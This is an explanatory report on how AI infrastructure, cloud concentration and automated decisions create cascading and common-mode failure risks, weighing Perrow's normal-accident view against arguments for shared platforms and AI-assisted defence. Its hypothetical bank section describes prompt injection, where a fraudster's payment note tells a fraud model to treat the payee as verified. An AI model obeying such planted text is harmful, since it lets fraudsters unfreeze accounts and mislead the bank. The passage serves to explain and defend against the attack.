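# Cyber-vulnerability from networked AI infrastructure and dependence on automated decisions

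## What depends on what when AI is built into infrastructure

Most people and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) as an online service. AI infrastructure is everything such a service needs to run: power, data centres, chips, cloud services, models, software libraries and connectors. Operators of older infrastructure have also begun to use AI in their own work. Many use an automated decision system, which is software that makes or recommends a decision, such as blocking a payment or rerouting traffic, with little or no human input. Some electricity companies now run partly on AI while supplying the power that AI needs. A fault or an attack at one point can reach organisations that have never dealt with each other, and researchers disagree about how dangerous that is.

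Critical infrastructure means systems whose loss would badly damage a country's security, economy, public health or safety. In the United States, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn’t Have to Break Things*, private companies make up 80 percent of its owners and operators. They use AI for dashboards on top of industrial control systems, for balancing load in real time and, more recently, for decision support from several AI agents working together. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text.

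### The layers, from the power station to the desk

*The AI Supply Chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), divides the AI industry into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies adapt) and applications. Because these layers describe markets, anyone tracing a failure also needs to consider the electricity that powers the hardware and the people who use the applications.

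Electricity comes from a regional utility, which also supplies the homes, hospitals and factories on the same lines. Data centres, the buildings that house and cool the computers, usually keep batteries and generators for short interruptions. Cloud companies own many of these buildings and rent space in others, and one site can host thousands of customers who do not know they share it. The chips inside are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, and Nvidia serves most of the market for them, as Conversable Economist's *The AI Market Ecosystem* (2025) notes. Unlike a shortage in the other layers, a chip shortage does not stop a service that is already running, but a flaw in a common chip, or in the software that drives it, could affect nearly everyone who runs AI.

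A handful of very large companies dominate cloud computing, the business of renting out computing power. In 2025, 54.6% of companies in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used cloud computing, as did 84.1% of those with 250 or more staff, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026). A few developers train the most capable AI models, so a bank, a hospital and a software company may all be using the same model at the same moment. Some firms download a model and run it on their own machines, which means they no longer depend on the developer staying online, but they still have whatever flaws the model has.

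The model is surrounded by code that outsiders rarely notice. Libraries are ready-made software that programmers reuse, often free of charge. They are sometimes maintained by volunteers, and a popular one can end up inside thousands of products. Connectors link a model to a database, a mailbox or a payment system. Specialist vendors sell some connectors, and the user organisation's own programmers write others. The user organisation builds or buys the application that runs on top of these, and an employee acts on the application's output. That employee works for only one organisation but may be responsible for thousands of automated decisions a day.

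A shared provider is a supplier, such as a cloud or model company, that many organisations depend on. Large technology companies are active in all five of the BIS paper's layers, as Gambacorta and Shreeti point out in *Big techs' AI empire*, so the layers are less separate than the list suggests. If a firm buys cloud services from one company and a model from another, both may run in the same data centre. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis to watch for cross-border risks, warned in FSB (2025) that generative AI in finance relies on a small number of suppliers of hardware, cloud infrastructure and pre-trained models. The full report adds that limited data and poor transparency make these dependencies hard for the FSB and national authorities to monitor.

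### Dependence in one direction and in two

The standard terms come from *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001), which defines a dependency as a link through which the state of one infrastructure influences, or relies upon, the state of another. Two systems are interdependent when each needs the other to work. Most customers of a model provider are only dependent, because losing one of them would barely affect the provider. AI and the power grid come closer to interdependence. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), observes that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid while itself needing power, water and telecommunications. This kind of interdependence is older than AI, since grids already rely on communication networks for control and those networks rely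 on the grid for power.

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly sort these links into four types, which Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, restate in plainer terms:

- **Physical** links carry goods or resources. A data centre needs electricity and often cooling water.
- **Cyber** links carry information. A grid operator may take its forecast of tomorrow's demand from a model in someone else's cloud.
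- **Geographic** links exist because things stand close together. One flood can reach a data centre and the telephone exchange next door, though neither uses the other.
- **Logical** links cover whatever is left, mostly human decisions about money, rules and staff.

Infrastructure often keeps running after it loses a cyber link, but its operators can no longer see what it is doing. *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies* (Petit and Lewis, 2015) reproduces an example from Idaho National Laboratory: when a grid's remote control system fails, the grid does not shut down by itself, but operators can no longer monitor or operate its breakers remotely. The paper's example of a logical link is the Chalk River reactor in Canada, which made a third of the world's medical radioisotopes. The government ordered it shut down after leaks of heavy water, and the 2009 closure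 caused a worldwide shortage because only one of the four other such reactors was producing. Although AI was not involved, a developer that withdrew a model over a safety concern would put its customers in much the same position, without service even though every machine still worked.

Dependence can also be indirect. Lewis and Petit call a link "second-order" when an organization depends on its supplier's supplier. For example, a water company that has never bought any AI may still rely on it through its bank or telephone network.

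### Two ways for many things to fail

In a cascading failure, one part's breakdown causes the next part to break down, and so on. Lewis and Petit describe an electricity substation that supplies both homes and a water company's pumping stations. If the substation fails, the pumps stop and the taps run dry.

A common-mode failure is the simultaneous failure of several systems from one shared cause, without one triggering the next. Much of the engineering literature uses the term "common-cause failure". CIPedia's *Common Cause Failure*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, gives the example of a hurricane that blocks roads and damages telephone and power lines at the same time. A second server running the same model protects against a broken server but not against an error in the model, because both servers share it.

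The two can combine, and one failure can also make another worse. *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures* (Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche, 2008) distinguishes computer faults that operators know about from masked faults, which nobody has noticed. A masked fault may be passive, hiding trouble on the grid, or active, causing the computers to make unnecessary changes to the grid. The paper's example is the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada. Monitoring software had failed, and a power-line incident that operators might have confined spread across the grid. The software was conventional, not AI, but an automated decision system making unnoticed errors would also have a masked fault.

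### One payment, followed through the layers

A hypothetical bank handles two million payments a day. It used to check them for fraud with fixed rules on its own computers. Now, when a customer pays a builder, the bank's software gathers the amount, the device, the payee's history and the customer's note, and a connector sends them to a model at a shared provider. The provider rents chips in a cloud company's data centre, which draws power from a regional grid. The model returns a risk score in a fifth of a second. The bank's software lets most payments through and holds one in a thousand, or 2,000 a day, for five analysts to release or refuse.

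The new arrangement enlarges the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker could enter or influence a system. It now includes the provider's staff accounts, the connector and every library that either company uses. Corrupting one of those libraries is a supply-chain attack, an attack on a supplier's software or service that reaches the supplier's customers. The library's maintainers can issue a patch, a software update that repairs a flaw, but the bank stays exposed until everyone in the chain has installed it. If the model reads text, a fraudster can also write in the customer's note that the model should treat the payee as already verified. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system follows them. A model that takes in only numbers is not vulnerable to this attack. If the bank lets a text-reading model unfreeze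 accounts by itself, the model is an AI agent, and a successful injection can get an account unfrozen as well as produce a wrong score.

Failures also spread further than before. Suppose the data centre loses power for longer than its generators can cover. The provider stops returning scores, the bank's software keeps waiting for them, and the builder goes unpaid. The bank's engineers must choose in advance between letting unscored payments through, which invites fraud, and blocking them, which leaves honest customers unable to pay. Nobody can make that choice in the fifth of a second available during an outage. Engineers call this tight coupling, a design with so little slack or delay between parts that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. The bank needs a fallback, a way to keep the service running by hand or on another system when the automated one fails. The old rules might work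 as a fallback if someone has kept them up to date.

The provider can do damage without an outage. Suppose it updates a model that forty banks use, and the new version mistakes a common kind of wage payment for fraud. All forty banks then block wages on the same morning. This is a common-mode failure, made possible by monoculture, the use of the same software or model by so many organisations that one flaw affects them all. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a failed model at a bank, where someone might get an unneeded fraud alert, with a failed control system at a utility, where the power goes out. The contrast is fair for one bank with its own model, but much weaker when forty banks share one. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, told financial firms in August 2026 to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to The Record's *Cyber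 risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance*. He was mainly concerned with AI-assisted attacks, but a bad update would test the same preparations.

The analysts are supposed to catch the model's mistakes. Each has 400 held payments to judge in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each payment without a break. The model is usually right, so agreeing with it is usually safe, and the payments it wrongly lets through never reach the analysts' screens. Both problems fall under automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, or to miss what the automation fails to flag. After some years, the analysts may also lose their own skill at judging payments because they rely on the model, which is called deskilling. If the model fails altogether, checking all two million payments by hand at the same pace would take 5,000 analysts.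 In June 2026 the FSB consulted on 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI, which the law firm Orrick (2026) summarises. The practices include human oversight under the management of AI systems over their life, and business continuity under the risks from suppliers. In the invented bank, the same five analysts may have to provide both.

### How many organisations are in this position

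Surveys give very different estimates of how many firms use AI, largely because their questions differ. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. Most of the executives use it themselves, but average use is only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten report no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026) reports a much lower OECD estimate that 20% of enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025. Among enterprises with at least 250 employees, 52% did.

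Figures for infrastructure operators are scarce. The National Bank of Ukraine surveyed managers at 658 firms in August 2026 and found that 23.4% of the firms already used AI, up from 13.1% in 2025, according to Minfin's *Український бізнес масово переходить на ШІ* (2026). In energy and water supply, the share with no plans to use it remained relatively high. A country at war is a poor guide to others, but this finding does not fit well with the Carnegie study's statement that critical infrastructure sectors increasingly rely on AI for their core operations. None of these surveys measures dependence, because they count a firm that drafts letters with a chatbot the same as one whose payments stop when the model goes down, and they leave out firms that depend on AI only through their suppliers.

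### Three views of the danger

Some researchers hold that interdependence makes large failures inevitable, however careful each operator is. A report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes the milder claim that one attack on the AI sector could have cascading effects across several industries, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). Others think shared platforms and automated defence make systems safer, because a large provider can repair a flaw for all its customers at once and software can search for weaknesses on a scale no team could manage. An opinion essay, Hindustan Times' *How AI Can Prevent More System Outages*, argues that AI developers should aim their models at hidden chokepoints, and cites a nationwide grounding of US flights that it traces to a single router, not to any AI system. A third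 group sees human checking as the weakest part. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) shares much of that worry and proposes a trained reserve who could keep vital services going if AI systems were hacked, shut down or less reliable than promised. These groups disagree about questions that evidence can at least narrow: when a local fault becomes a system-wide one, whether different AI systems make the same mistakes at the same time, how much connections between them help attackers, whether AI-assisted bug finding favours defenders, how far data centres and power grids endanger each other, and whether people can still check what the machines decide.

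## The case that interdependence makes large failures inevitable

Proponents of this view argue that when AI services, clouds, power lines and customers all depend on one another, small faults will sometimes combine into large failures, and that no single company can prevent this, however careful it is. The argument combines two older ones. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have accidents, and Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that failures become large when nearly everyone uses the same software.

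### Why Perrow calls some accidents normal

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which a series of individually minor faults led to part of the reactor core melting. When a pump stopped, the backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then stuck open, while a light on the control panel made it look shut. The operators believed the reactor held too much water and cut the emergency cooling.

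Perrow starts from the fact that parts break and people make mistakes. Backups handle most of these failures, but only where someone expected them. In some systems the parts also affect each other "outside the normal production sequence", as Perrow puts it in a passage quoted in Hidden Cove's *when accidents are normal*. He calls this interactive complexity. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* gives the resulting test: an accident is a component failure accident if the designers anticipated how the failures would interact, and a system accident if they did not.

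Talking About Organizations explains that operators of a complex system may also be unable to work out what it is doing, even with plenty of meters and indicators. Their corrections can then make matters worse. Tight coupling removes the time they would need to find out. Perrow thought the danger lay in the combination of complexity and tight coupling, which a nuclear plant has. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to predict, and a university is complex, but a problem in one department seldom stops the others.

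Perrow argued that adding warnings and safeguards makes a system more complex, and so may create new kinds of accident. The publisher's summary of his book gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. He also thought that reorganising the staff would not solve the problem, because a complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs everybody to follow a central plan at once. He doubted that one organisation could do both.

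An AI version might start with a bank that runs its fraud checks and customer chat on the same provider's models. An update makes the fraud model slightly stricter, so the bank holds more payments and more customers write to the chat. The extra traffic slows the provider down. Fraud scores now arrive too late, the bank's software blocks every payment without a score, and still more customers write in. Every part is working as its designers intended, and the whole cycle could take only minutes.

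Perrow never analysed AI. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Charles Perrow*, he extended his framework to concentrated infrastructure in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), and later researchers, including Matthijs Maas, applied it to AI.

### Why a shared flaw makes the failure large

Perrow's argument leaves open how far an accident will spread. Geer and his six co-authors, all security specialists, gave a reason to expect it to spread widely. They were writing about Microsoft Windows, which made up 94 percent of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. They argued that an attack threatens a whole society if its target is unique and indispensable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, or if it spreads uncontrollably from machine to machine. A society can concentrate its defenses on a unique target but not on millions of ordinary computers. The worms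 of the time (programs that copy themselves across a network) spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses.

A monoculture can make a failure cascade, because an infection spreads from one machine to the next only if the next has the same flaw. Geer and colleagues therefore argue that spare machines are little help against an attack that spreads this way. They proposed diversifying, so that no operating system ran on more than half the machines in government or in a critical industry.

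*CyberInsecurity* claims that a 50 percent limit "would moot monoculture risk", but this is too strong. Such a limit makes total failures rarer and partial failures more common, and it does so only if the alternatives really differ. For example, forty banks that all use one model might face a one-in-100 chance each year of a fault that stops them all. If the banks were split evenly between two models, each with the same chance of a fault, and the faults were unrelated, the chance of all forty stopping in the same year would fall to one in 10,000. The chance of at least twenty stopping would roughly double, to about one in 50, and the average number of stopped banks would not change.

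The report also argues that patching cannot keep up. Above a certain complexity, repairing one flaw tends to introduce another, and operators of critical infrastructure avoid casual patching because they cannot risk a breakdown. When the Slammer worm struck in 2003, a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for six months. The report's numbers on complexity are weaker because they come from a rule of thumb, not a count of flaws. It assumes that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, estimates that Windows had four to six times as much code as its competitors, and concludes that Windows should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws.

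Critics also questioned the motives behind the report. Its publisher was an industry association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, and Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* suggested that the authors might have undermined their independence by working with the association. The security firm @stake fired Geer over the report. The association maintained that the authors had reached their conclusions independently, and the reasoning about shared flaws does not depend on who published it.

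*CyberInsecurity* ends by saying that its comments would apply to any entity with similar dominance. People who hold this view apply its argument about Windows to large model and cloud companies. The International Monetary Fund made much the same point about finance in May 2026. According to Diena.lt's *TVF įspėja apie „neišvengiamas“ DI keliamas grėsmes*, it warned that reliance on a few platforms and cloud providers can magnify the effect of any weakness that an attacker exploits, and that firms must also be able to contain an incident and recover because attackers will inevitably get past some defences. The comparison with Windows is imperfect because a provider that hosts its own model can repair it for all customers at once, though it can also break the model for all of them.

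The possibility of attack also strengthens Perrow's argument, because an attacker can look for faults that work together and trigger them deliberately, while a system accident requires several faults to coincide by chance. *CyberInsecurity* gives the example of the Nimda worm, which could use any of five separate flaws to spread.

### Who argues this in 2026

Bob Kolasky, Ariel Levite and John Pendleton of the Carnegie Endowment give the fullest diagnosis. In 2024 they warned about the concentration of data and systems in a handful of cloud companies, and they regard several large outages since then as confirmation. They now argue that AI increases this concentration and, as it gradually replaces workers, leaves fewer opportunities for people to step in while something is going wrong or to reverse course afterwards. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting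 their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. But they stop short of calling large failures inevitable. They think whether infrastructure ends up stronger or more fragile depends on choices that will soon become very costly to change.

Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford, told the Los Angeles Times in *‘It’s not fine’*, "Buying more complexity, that means you're buying more vulnerability." He was speaking after a run of outages in November 2026, which companies and officials mostly blamed on faulty updates and technical errors, not on AI. Lin thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind all of the outages, though he could not rule it out.

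Two advocacy reports apply the argument directly to AI infrastructure. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that disruptions in data centres could trigger cascading failures in other critical systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) adds that the weaknesses cross company lines, so no company can defend against them alone, and that malicious code could spread through AI services while the services still seem to work well. Both reports call for more protection, which implies that the danger can be reduced.

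Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund, is managing money on the basis of "a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year", according to Attar and Habib (2026) in *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*. They argue that defenders must fix every serious bug, while an attacker needs only one. They report that attacks using a flaw before any patch exists have roughly doubled since developers released the first openly downloadable models with real hacking ability. The average time between a flaw's public disclosure and the first attack on it has fallen from a month to 11 days, they say, and programmers with AI tools are writing new code faster than anyone can secure it. The firm also built its own record of cyber incidents from public disclosures, press coverage and company filings, corrected it for late reporting, and found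 exponential growth.

These trends support the claim that attacks are increasing, but they are not enough to derive the figure of one in three. That would also require knowing how likely a successful attack is to spread through the economy and how much damage it would do, and Attar and Habib leave potential impacts to a later piece. They also acknowledge that a person still directs most AI-assisted attacks. The figure is best read as a planning assumption, since an investor can sensibly prepare for a loss that it considers less likely than not.

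A year without such an attack would not settle the matter either, because even Bridgewater's estimate makes such a year more likely than not. Someone who began with equal credence in Bridgewater's estimate and a rival estimate of one in 20 should still have about 41 percent credence in Bridgewater's after that year.

### What "inevitable" leaves open

Perrow did not mean that system accidents happen often. As Psych Safety puts it, they are normal in the sense that the system's structure will produce them sooner or later. If the chance of a large accident is p in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For any p above zero this approaches certainty as n grows. But the wait varies enormously:

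| Chance of an accident each year | Chance within 10 years | Years until an accident is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 693 |

All three rows describe an "inevitable" accident. A government would spend heavily to avoid the top row and might reasonably accept the bottom one, but it cannot determine from Perrow's premises which row it is in.

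The formula also assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. If the risk starts at one in 10 and operators halve it every year, the chance that an accident ever happens is only about 19 percent. The argument for inevitability therefore depends on the claim that safety work cannot keep reducing the risk. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for American health workers, states the theory in this strong form, saying that in such systems a major accident becomes more probable over time, whatever steps people take to increase safety. There is some evidence that safety measures can cause failures. VandeHei and Allen's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that most of the November outages appear to have come from attempts to secure systems against future attacks. But the fact that some safeguards cause failures does not show that none of them reduces risk overall. Commercial flying has become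 far safer since the 1960s, even though aircraft and air traffic control have become more complex.

Perrow was concerned with catastrophes. His standard, quoted in a *Book Review* on Ohio University's website, was the power to kill hundreds of people at once, or to shorten or cripple the lives of thousands or more. A day without card payments falls far short of that. The more than 50 leaders whom VandeHei and Allen interviewed agreed that disruptive attacks will be constant over the next 18 months, but they did not consider a large-scale catastrophe inevitable, according to Inc. Russia, which summarised the article. One reason, relayed by the Greek site Ot.gr, is that the American grid has thousands of separate utilities and no single switch, so even a successful attack would probably stay regional. The monoculture argument is strongest if many of those utilities come to rely on the same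 model or cloud, because that would weaken this protection.

### Organisations that rarely fail

The best-known reply to Perrow came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley. In the 1980s they began studying organisations that, by Perrow's reasoning, should have had frequent disasters but did not. Their cases, none of which depended on AI, included air traffic control, a large electricity company and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets seconds apart beside fuel and weapons. Researchers call the resulting work high-reliability theory.

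On the carriers they found several people watching the same landing, constant training, and a rule that even the most junior sailor could stop flight operations if they saw a danger. They also found that the crew switched between a central plan and local judgement as needed, which Perrow had thought impossible. In quiet periods the crew followed the ordinary chain of command, and when the pace rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank.

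This is good evidence against the claim that complexity and tight coupling defeat every effort at safety. It is weaker evidence about very rare accidents. If the yearly risk of a disaster were one in 10, the chance of going twenty years without one would be only 12 percent, but if the risk were one in 1,000, such a run would be normal. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear arsenal, whose managers had every reason to keep it safe, and found a long series of close calls. Perrow's supporters can point to these, and to the bomber crashes at Palomares in Spain (1966) and Thule in Greenland (1968), which set off the conventional explosives inside nuclear bombs. His opponents can reply that no accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion.

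*Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finds limits in both theories. It credits Perrow with recognising the difficulties but calls him "unnecessarily pessimistic" about dealing with them. It proposes designing safety into the system as a whole.

It is doubtful how far the carriers' record applies to AI infrastructure, however capable the AI is. A carrier has one captain, and its crew rehearse together on equipment that changes slowly. A bank, its model provider, the provider's cloud company and the volunteers who maintain a shared software library have no common commander and may never have spoken to each other, and the model they all rely on may change several times a year. Air traffic control and electricity networks are closer comparisons because they coordinate many separate organisations. They do this with common procedures, shared information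 and deliberate slack, such as the distance controllers keep between aircraft. AI providers and their customers could adopt similar habits, but a customer cannot add slack to a service it does not control, and a provider may not know which of its customers' operations would stop if it failed.

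## The case that shared platforms and automated defence make systems safer

People who favour shared platforms argue that many small organisations running their own systems badly do more harm than the occasional failure of a platform that specialists run well. A rural hospital that leaves a large cloud company, for example, will probably move to a few servers of its own, looked after by one or two technicians who are also responsible for everything else.

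### What a large provider can afford

Much of the cost of security is the same for a small organisation as for a large one. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch for intruders at all times takes at least five employees on 40-hour weeks. A small bank may not have five technical staff in total. A provider with 10,000 customers can divide the same five salaries among them, so that each customer pays for 72 seconds of work a week.

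In *Third-party dependencies in cloud services* (2019), the FSB noted that cloud companies invest heavily in security and spread their data centres across regions, which may make an individual bank considerably more resilient, though it was also concerned about concentration. Aldasoro and colleagues found that cyber incidents cost less in countries that invest more in cloud services (cited in Asensio, Bouveret and Harris, *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks*, 2021). But those countries may also be better at security in other ways, and the data contained only small losses, so the finding may not hold for rare, very large ones.

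The other advantage is speed. Uddagiri writes in *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0* that skilled attackers increasingly exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure. If someone publishes a flaw on a Friday evening, a provider can repair it for every customer that night, while the hospital's technician may not hear of it until Monday. Automated defence can also cut off an infected computer before anyone has read the alert.

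Uniform software can help detect flaws and attacks. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed having copies of the same program watch for both and alert one another. One copy's warning is useful to all the others because they share its weaknesses.

However, a shared platform can spread a faulty fix as quickly as a sound one. *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft's email service failed for nearly 24 hours on 12 November 2026, and that at the worst point more than 80% of its network gateway servers stopped responding. The reported cause was a defect in a fix for those servers, not an attack or an AI model. A provider can limit this danger by trying each fix on a few machines first, but that leaves the other machines exposed to the original flaw for longer.

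### Which attacks diversity stops

Geer and colleagues recommended diversity as the cure for monoculture. The Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider thought this too simple. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), they argued that a monoculture can be a sensible defence if its owner adds automated diversity, meaning software that varies its own internal details from one machine to the next.

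They had set out the reasoning after a 2007 workshop for the United States Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), divides attacks into three classes:

| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of identical systems | Effect of varied systems |
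|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | A mistake in how someone set up the system | Safer, because experts can perfect one set-up | Riskier, because every machine is another chance for a mistake |
| Technology attack | A programming or design error | Riskier, because one error works everywhere | Safer, because an attack on one system may fail on the next |
| Trust attack | One machine's misplaced trust in another | Fewer different ways in | Riskier, because any weak machine opens the way to the rest |

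Suppose an office has 100 computers that trust one another, and local staff set up each one separately, with a 1% chance each time of leaving it open to attack. The chance that at least one is open is about 63%, and an intruder needs only one to start reaching the others. If experts design a single set-up for all the computers, with the same 1% chance of a mistake, the chance of an opening falls to 1%, although a mistake would then expose all 100 machines.

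Automated diversity defends against some of the technology attacks that remain. Many attacks depend on knowing where a program keeps certain code or data in memory. If the program shuffles these locations, the attack uses the wrong one and usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. The office still buys and maintains one product, but an attacker can no longer count on one method working everywhere.

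Memory randomisation works only with some probability, and it turns break-ins into outages, which is a poor trade for an emergency call centre. It also doesn't help when the attacker abuses something the software does by design. For example, it would not stop prompt injection, which works through the meaning of a text rather than its location in memory.

Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with identical desktops because the participants believed, without data to confirm it, that configuration attacks were the most common kind. They also expected attackers to turn to technology and trust attacks once the easy vulnerabilities were gone, and warned of serious risk if the Air Force did not prepare.

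Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, moved some way towards this position. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he observed that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and protective software. He also thought that many organisations lack the expertise to run two systems, and that two are little better than one, although a total shutdown is much less likely when the two have unrelated flaws. He still considered monoculture dangerous, but thought protecting the existing infrastructure mattered more than diversifying it.

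### The AI developers' claim that defenders can go first

AI companies extend the argument from repairing known flaws to finding unknown ones. If a model can search a program for flaws cheaply, the program's owners can run the search before an attacker does, and each repair removes that flaw for everyone who installs it. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations an unreleased model for finding flaws. The company described the project as a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* it hoped for a permanent one.

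OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, puts more stress on timing. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it warns that "defenders have a narrowing window to prepare" and proposes giving trusted defenders its best models before attackers use similar ones at scale. As an example, the company describes using a model to find two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code. Google issued a fix after OpenAI reported them. OpenAI made the same case in October after researchers using AI found PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in the web language PHP, as Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first*.

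Finding a flaw makes a system safer only if someone then repairs it. OpenAI acknowledged in June that its models were finding flaws faster than defenders could fix them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). The company therefore wants to automate the repairs as well.

Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument, because they sell the models they recommend to defenders. When OpenAI launched Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, organisations that wanted to use it had to request a scan or contact the sales team (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic backed Glasswing with $100 million in credits for using its model (Carvão, 2026, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*). OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources. Such offers can help organisations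 such as community banks, and can also win the companies future customers.

The claim may still be true, but outsiders cannot yet check much of it. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation* reports that many of OpenAI's findings remain confidential while software owners prepare repairs. This secrecy is reasonable because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but for now it leaves the companies as the main judges of their own success.

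### Ten organisations and one platform

Suppose ten organisations each run their own system, and each system fails in 5% of years, independently of the others. All ten then move to a shared platform that fails in only 1% of years but takes them all down when it does.

| | Ten separate systems | One shared platform |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures a year | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one organisation fails in a year | 40% | 1% |
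| Chance that at least four fail | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | About 1 in 10 trillion | 1% |

The move makes each organisation five times less likely to fail, so each has a good reason to make it. But it also makes all ten about 100 billion times more likely to fail together. Someone who fears large failures and someone who trusts shared platforms can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the move is wise.

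Whether the shared platform is the better choice depends on how much worse a simultaneous failure is than ten separate ones. Suppose an ordinary failure causes one unit of harm, and a failure of all ten systems at once causes k times as much harm as ten ordinary failures. In an average year, the separate systems then cause 0.5 units of harm and the platform causes 1% × 10 × k, or 0.1k. The two are equal when k is 5, so the platform is better only if k is below 5.

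For ten online shops, k may be close to 1, because most customers can wait a day. For the ten hospitals of one region, it could be far above 5, because ambulances can take patients to the other nine when one hospital loses its systems, but have nowhere else to take them when all ten do. Separate failures can also be very expensive. In 2025 a cyberattack in which AI had no reported part stopped production at a single carmaker, Jaguar Land Rover, for five weeks and cost about £1.9 billion, the most of any cyber event in British history, according to Uddagiri.

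The figure of one in 10 trillion also makes the separate systems look safer than they are, because it is correct only if they have nothing in common. If all ten run the same software on their own machines, and each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a flaw stops every copy, then the chance of a joint failure is about one in 1,000. The platform would still be more likely to stop everyone, but by a factor of ten rather than 100 billion.

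### What economists find with real figures

Asensio and colleagues, writing for the European Union's securities regulator, built a more realistic version of this comparison. They modelled 20 clearing members, the firms that connect traders to a clearing house. The clearing house guarantees that trades go through. Each hour, a working firm has a fixed chance of breaking down and a broken one has a fixed chance of recovering. The economists estimated these chances from outages at clearing houses and at Google Cloud.

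A firm's own system has a 0.18% chance of failing each hour and, once down, a 78% chance of recovering each hour. For a cloud system, the chances are 0.056% and 24%. Cloud outages are therefore about a third as common, but they last about four hours on average, rather than just over one. On these figures, both systems are down for about 20 hours a year.

The risk to the whole market changes much more. The economists counted an event as systemic if at least three firms (four, in the article's table) were down together for two hours. Moving to the cloud made such an event about 1,000 times more likely. When they counted only outages of eight hours or more, repairing outages twice as fast reduced the risk more than having half as many of them.

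When every firm had a second cloud provider ready to take over immediately, the risk fell back to roughly that of separate systems. A firm may still decline to pay for a second provider, because much of the benefit goes to others. The result also depends on the two providers failing independently. The economists warn that assuming the separate firms fail independently exaggerates the risk that the cloud adds.

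### Insuring losses that arrive together

An insurer faces the same problem when it decides how much money to keep in reserve. Suppose it covers 1,000 organisations, pays one unit for each failure and wants enough money to cover claims in all but the worst year in 200, a common standard in European insurance. If the organisations run separate systems that each fail in 5% of years, the insurer expects 50 claims a year and needs about 70 units. If they all use the platform that fails in 1% of years, claims average ten a year, a fifth as many, but the insurer needs 1,000 units, about fourteen times the reserve.

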